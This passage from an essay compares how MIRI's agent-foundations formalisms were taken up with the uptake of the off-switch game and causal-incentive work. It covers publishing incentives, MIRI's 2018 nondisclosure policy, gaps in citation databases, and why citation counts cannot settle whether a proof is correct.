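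Experiments don't explain the outside uses of the off-switch game, though, because most of the five uses in the table are theoretical. These papers mostly took a model that fits in a three-row table, changed an assumption, such as the pattern of human error or the cost of asking, and worked out the result.

That is harder to do with the three formalisms. Changing what a trader may do in logical induction means checking that a fixed point still exists and that the trading firm still can't win. Changing a reflective oracle raises the same question about existence, which is why Meulemans and colleagues, when they designed their own, had to limit how many queries a program could make. Cartesian frames are easy to write down, but a frame makes no prediction that a critic could overturn by changing an assumption. By contrast, the off-switch game predicts that the robot will wait, and a reader can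 look for cases where it won't.

This explanation fits the record better than explanations based on experiments or length. It also fits Dragonevskiy's preprint, which took the idea of a bettor from logical induction but used bettors simple enough to train a language model against.

### Staff and students

In autumn 2016 MIRI employed seven technical researchers and paid seven contractors, on a budget of about $1.75 million. A university group of similar size has doctoral students, who must publish to graduate. They often continue with the same subject in jobs elsewhere, which produces a steady supply of follow-up papers. For example, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues made assistance games easier to solve in 2018, and Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up in 2025.

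MIRI's staff weren't under pressure to publish and didn't want to be. When Gregory Lewis asked about publications and citations during the 2016 fundraiser, a staff member answered that an institute outside academia could prioritize work that academic incentives neglect, and that if MIRI recreated "publish or perish" internally, it would be better off at a university. The staff member added that logical induction looked useful both as technical research and as a way to start academic collaborations, and that reflective oracles plausibly did too.

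Two careers suggest that people from MIRI could write for a wider audience, and that the difference in citations doesn't come down to the people. Ryan Carey joined MIRI as an assistant research fellow between August 2015 and autumn 2016, and three years later he was working with Tom Everitt on causal incentives. Ramana Kumar wrote with Benja Fallenstein about self-trusting programs before he co-wrote "Discovering Agents". Both later published where machine learning researchers look. By then they were using an established formalism, influence diagrams, and had colleagues at Oxford or DeepMind. Because the two changes came together, we can't tell from these careers which mattered more.

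### MIRI's decision to keep research private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication promised a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) says the policy covered its research overall, so it applied to agent foundations work as well as the new projects.

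MIRI gave several reasons in its 2018 announcement. It said it was in a hurry, and that explaining ideas to a wide audience took time away from finding new ones. It compared its unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which were far less useful to other people than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later wrote down. It also said that researchers thought more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nobody would share their ideas outside.

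The remaining reason was the fear of speeding up AI. MIRI illustrated it with two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing such an idea does no harm. Probability theory was central to discovering the methods that classify pictures, though it doesn't classify them by itself. MIRI thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea it had found, and preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

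The policy can't explain why the earlier papers had so few users at first. When it was announced in November 2018, logical induction had been public for two years and reflective oracles for more than three, but Kosoy's paper is the only outside use of either in the table from before then. Activity on reflective oracles had already dropped off after 2016. Most of the outside uses came after the announcement, when anyone could still read the original papers.

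The policy could have reduced the number of follow-up papers, each of which would have cited the first paper and given outsiders another chance to find it. Nobody outside MIRI can count how many it held back. The policy had exceptions. Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames at MIRI while it was in force, then explained them in thirteen public posts. The paper *Cartesian Frames* followed in 2021.

The announcement also contains a prediction that citations can partly test. MIRI argued that clear concepts tend to come from small communities and can then spread rapidly, as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had spread concern about AI. It concluded that trying to influence the wider field was a poor use of its time. MIRI also listed logical induction and reflective oracles among its successes at clearing up confusion. Both have exact definitions and proofs, but neither has spread rapidly.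 Either these weren't the concepts the field needed, or clarity isn't enough to make an idea spread.

### Links and versions that databases miss

Forum posts rarely appear in citation databases, so citation totals understate the discussion of all three formalisms. arXiv's lists of blogs that link to its papers are also incomplete. Its page for the long preprint by Garrabrant and colleagues shows two blog links, and its page for the conference version shows one. Yuan and Aaronson both wrote about the work in 2016, as did MIRI on its own blog. Some of those posts may have linked to MIRI's copy of the paper, and arXiv cannot detect such links.

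Counting forum links would raise the total for Cartesian frames the most, since most of the discussion of them took place on forums. But it would add few outsiders, because most people who post there already know the authors. The totals for assistance games and causal incentives would also rise, since forum posts discuss them too.

Split records also cause undercounting. On Jessica Taylor's page, dblp has eight entries for four results. Logical induction alone has three: the arXiv preprint, the conference paper and a copy in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive of reports. A fair comparison would combine the citations to every version and count each citing paper once. This could change a total considerably, but not whether a result has had outside use.

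### Why a total can't settle whether the work is right

Citation counts include papers that find mistakes in the work they cite. A database would count Wyeth and colleagues' correction of the 2016 grain of truth paper, and Garber and colleagues' objection to the off-switch result, the same way as praise. A paper with an attractive result and a questionable assumption may collect more citations than one with nothing to correct.

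A low citation count doesn't cast doubt on a proof. The theorems in "Logical Induction" are true if the arguments in its appendices are right, however often the paper is cited. More readers would make it more likely that someone had found any mistakes, but only if they checked the proofs, and a citation doesn't show whether they did.

Riedel and Deibel warn that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. They compare citations to Twitter, where the most discussed topics aren't the most important. They also advise particular care when using their data to judge MIRI, because of its unusual way of funding and organising research.

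Usefulness is easier to judge against the researchers' goals. In a 2018 announcement, MIRI said that logical induction gives "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" when they talk about mathematics. Someone could find that clue valuable and never write a paper that cites the work. In 2016 MIRI had also named a more demanding goal, which it called very ambitious, of developing by 2020 a version of AIXI that is fully part of the world it reasons about. MIRI said that logical induction looked like a promising step towards this goal, but that it was an open question how far logical induction and reflective oracles could go. In 2025 *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* still started from the complaint that AIXI stands outside its world.
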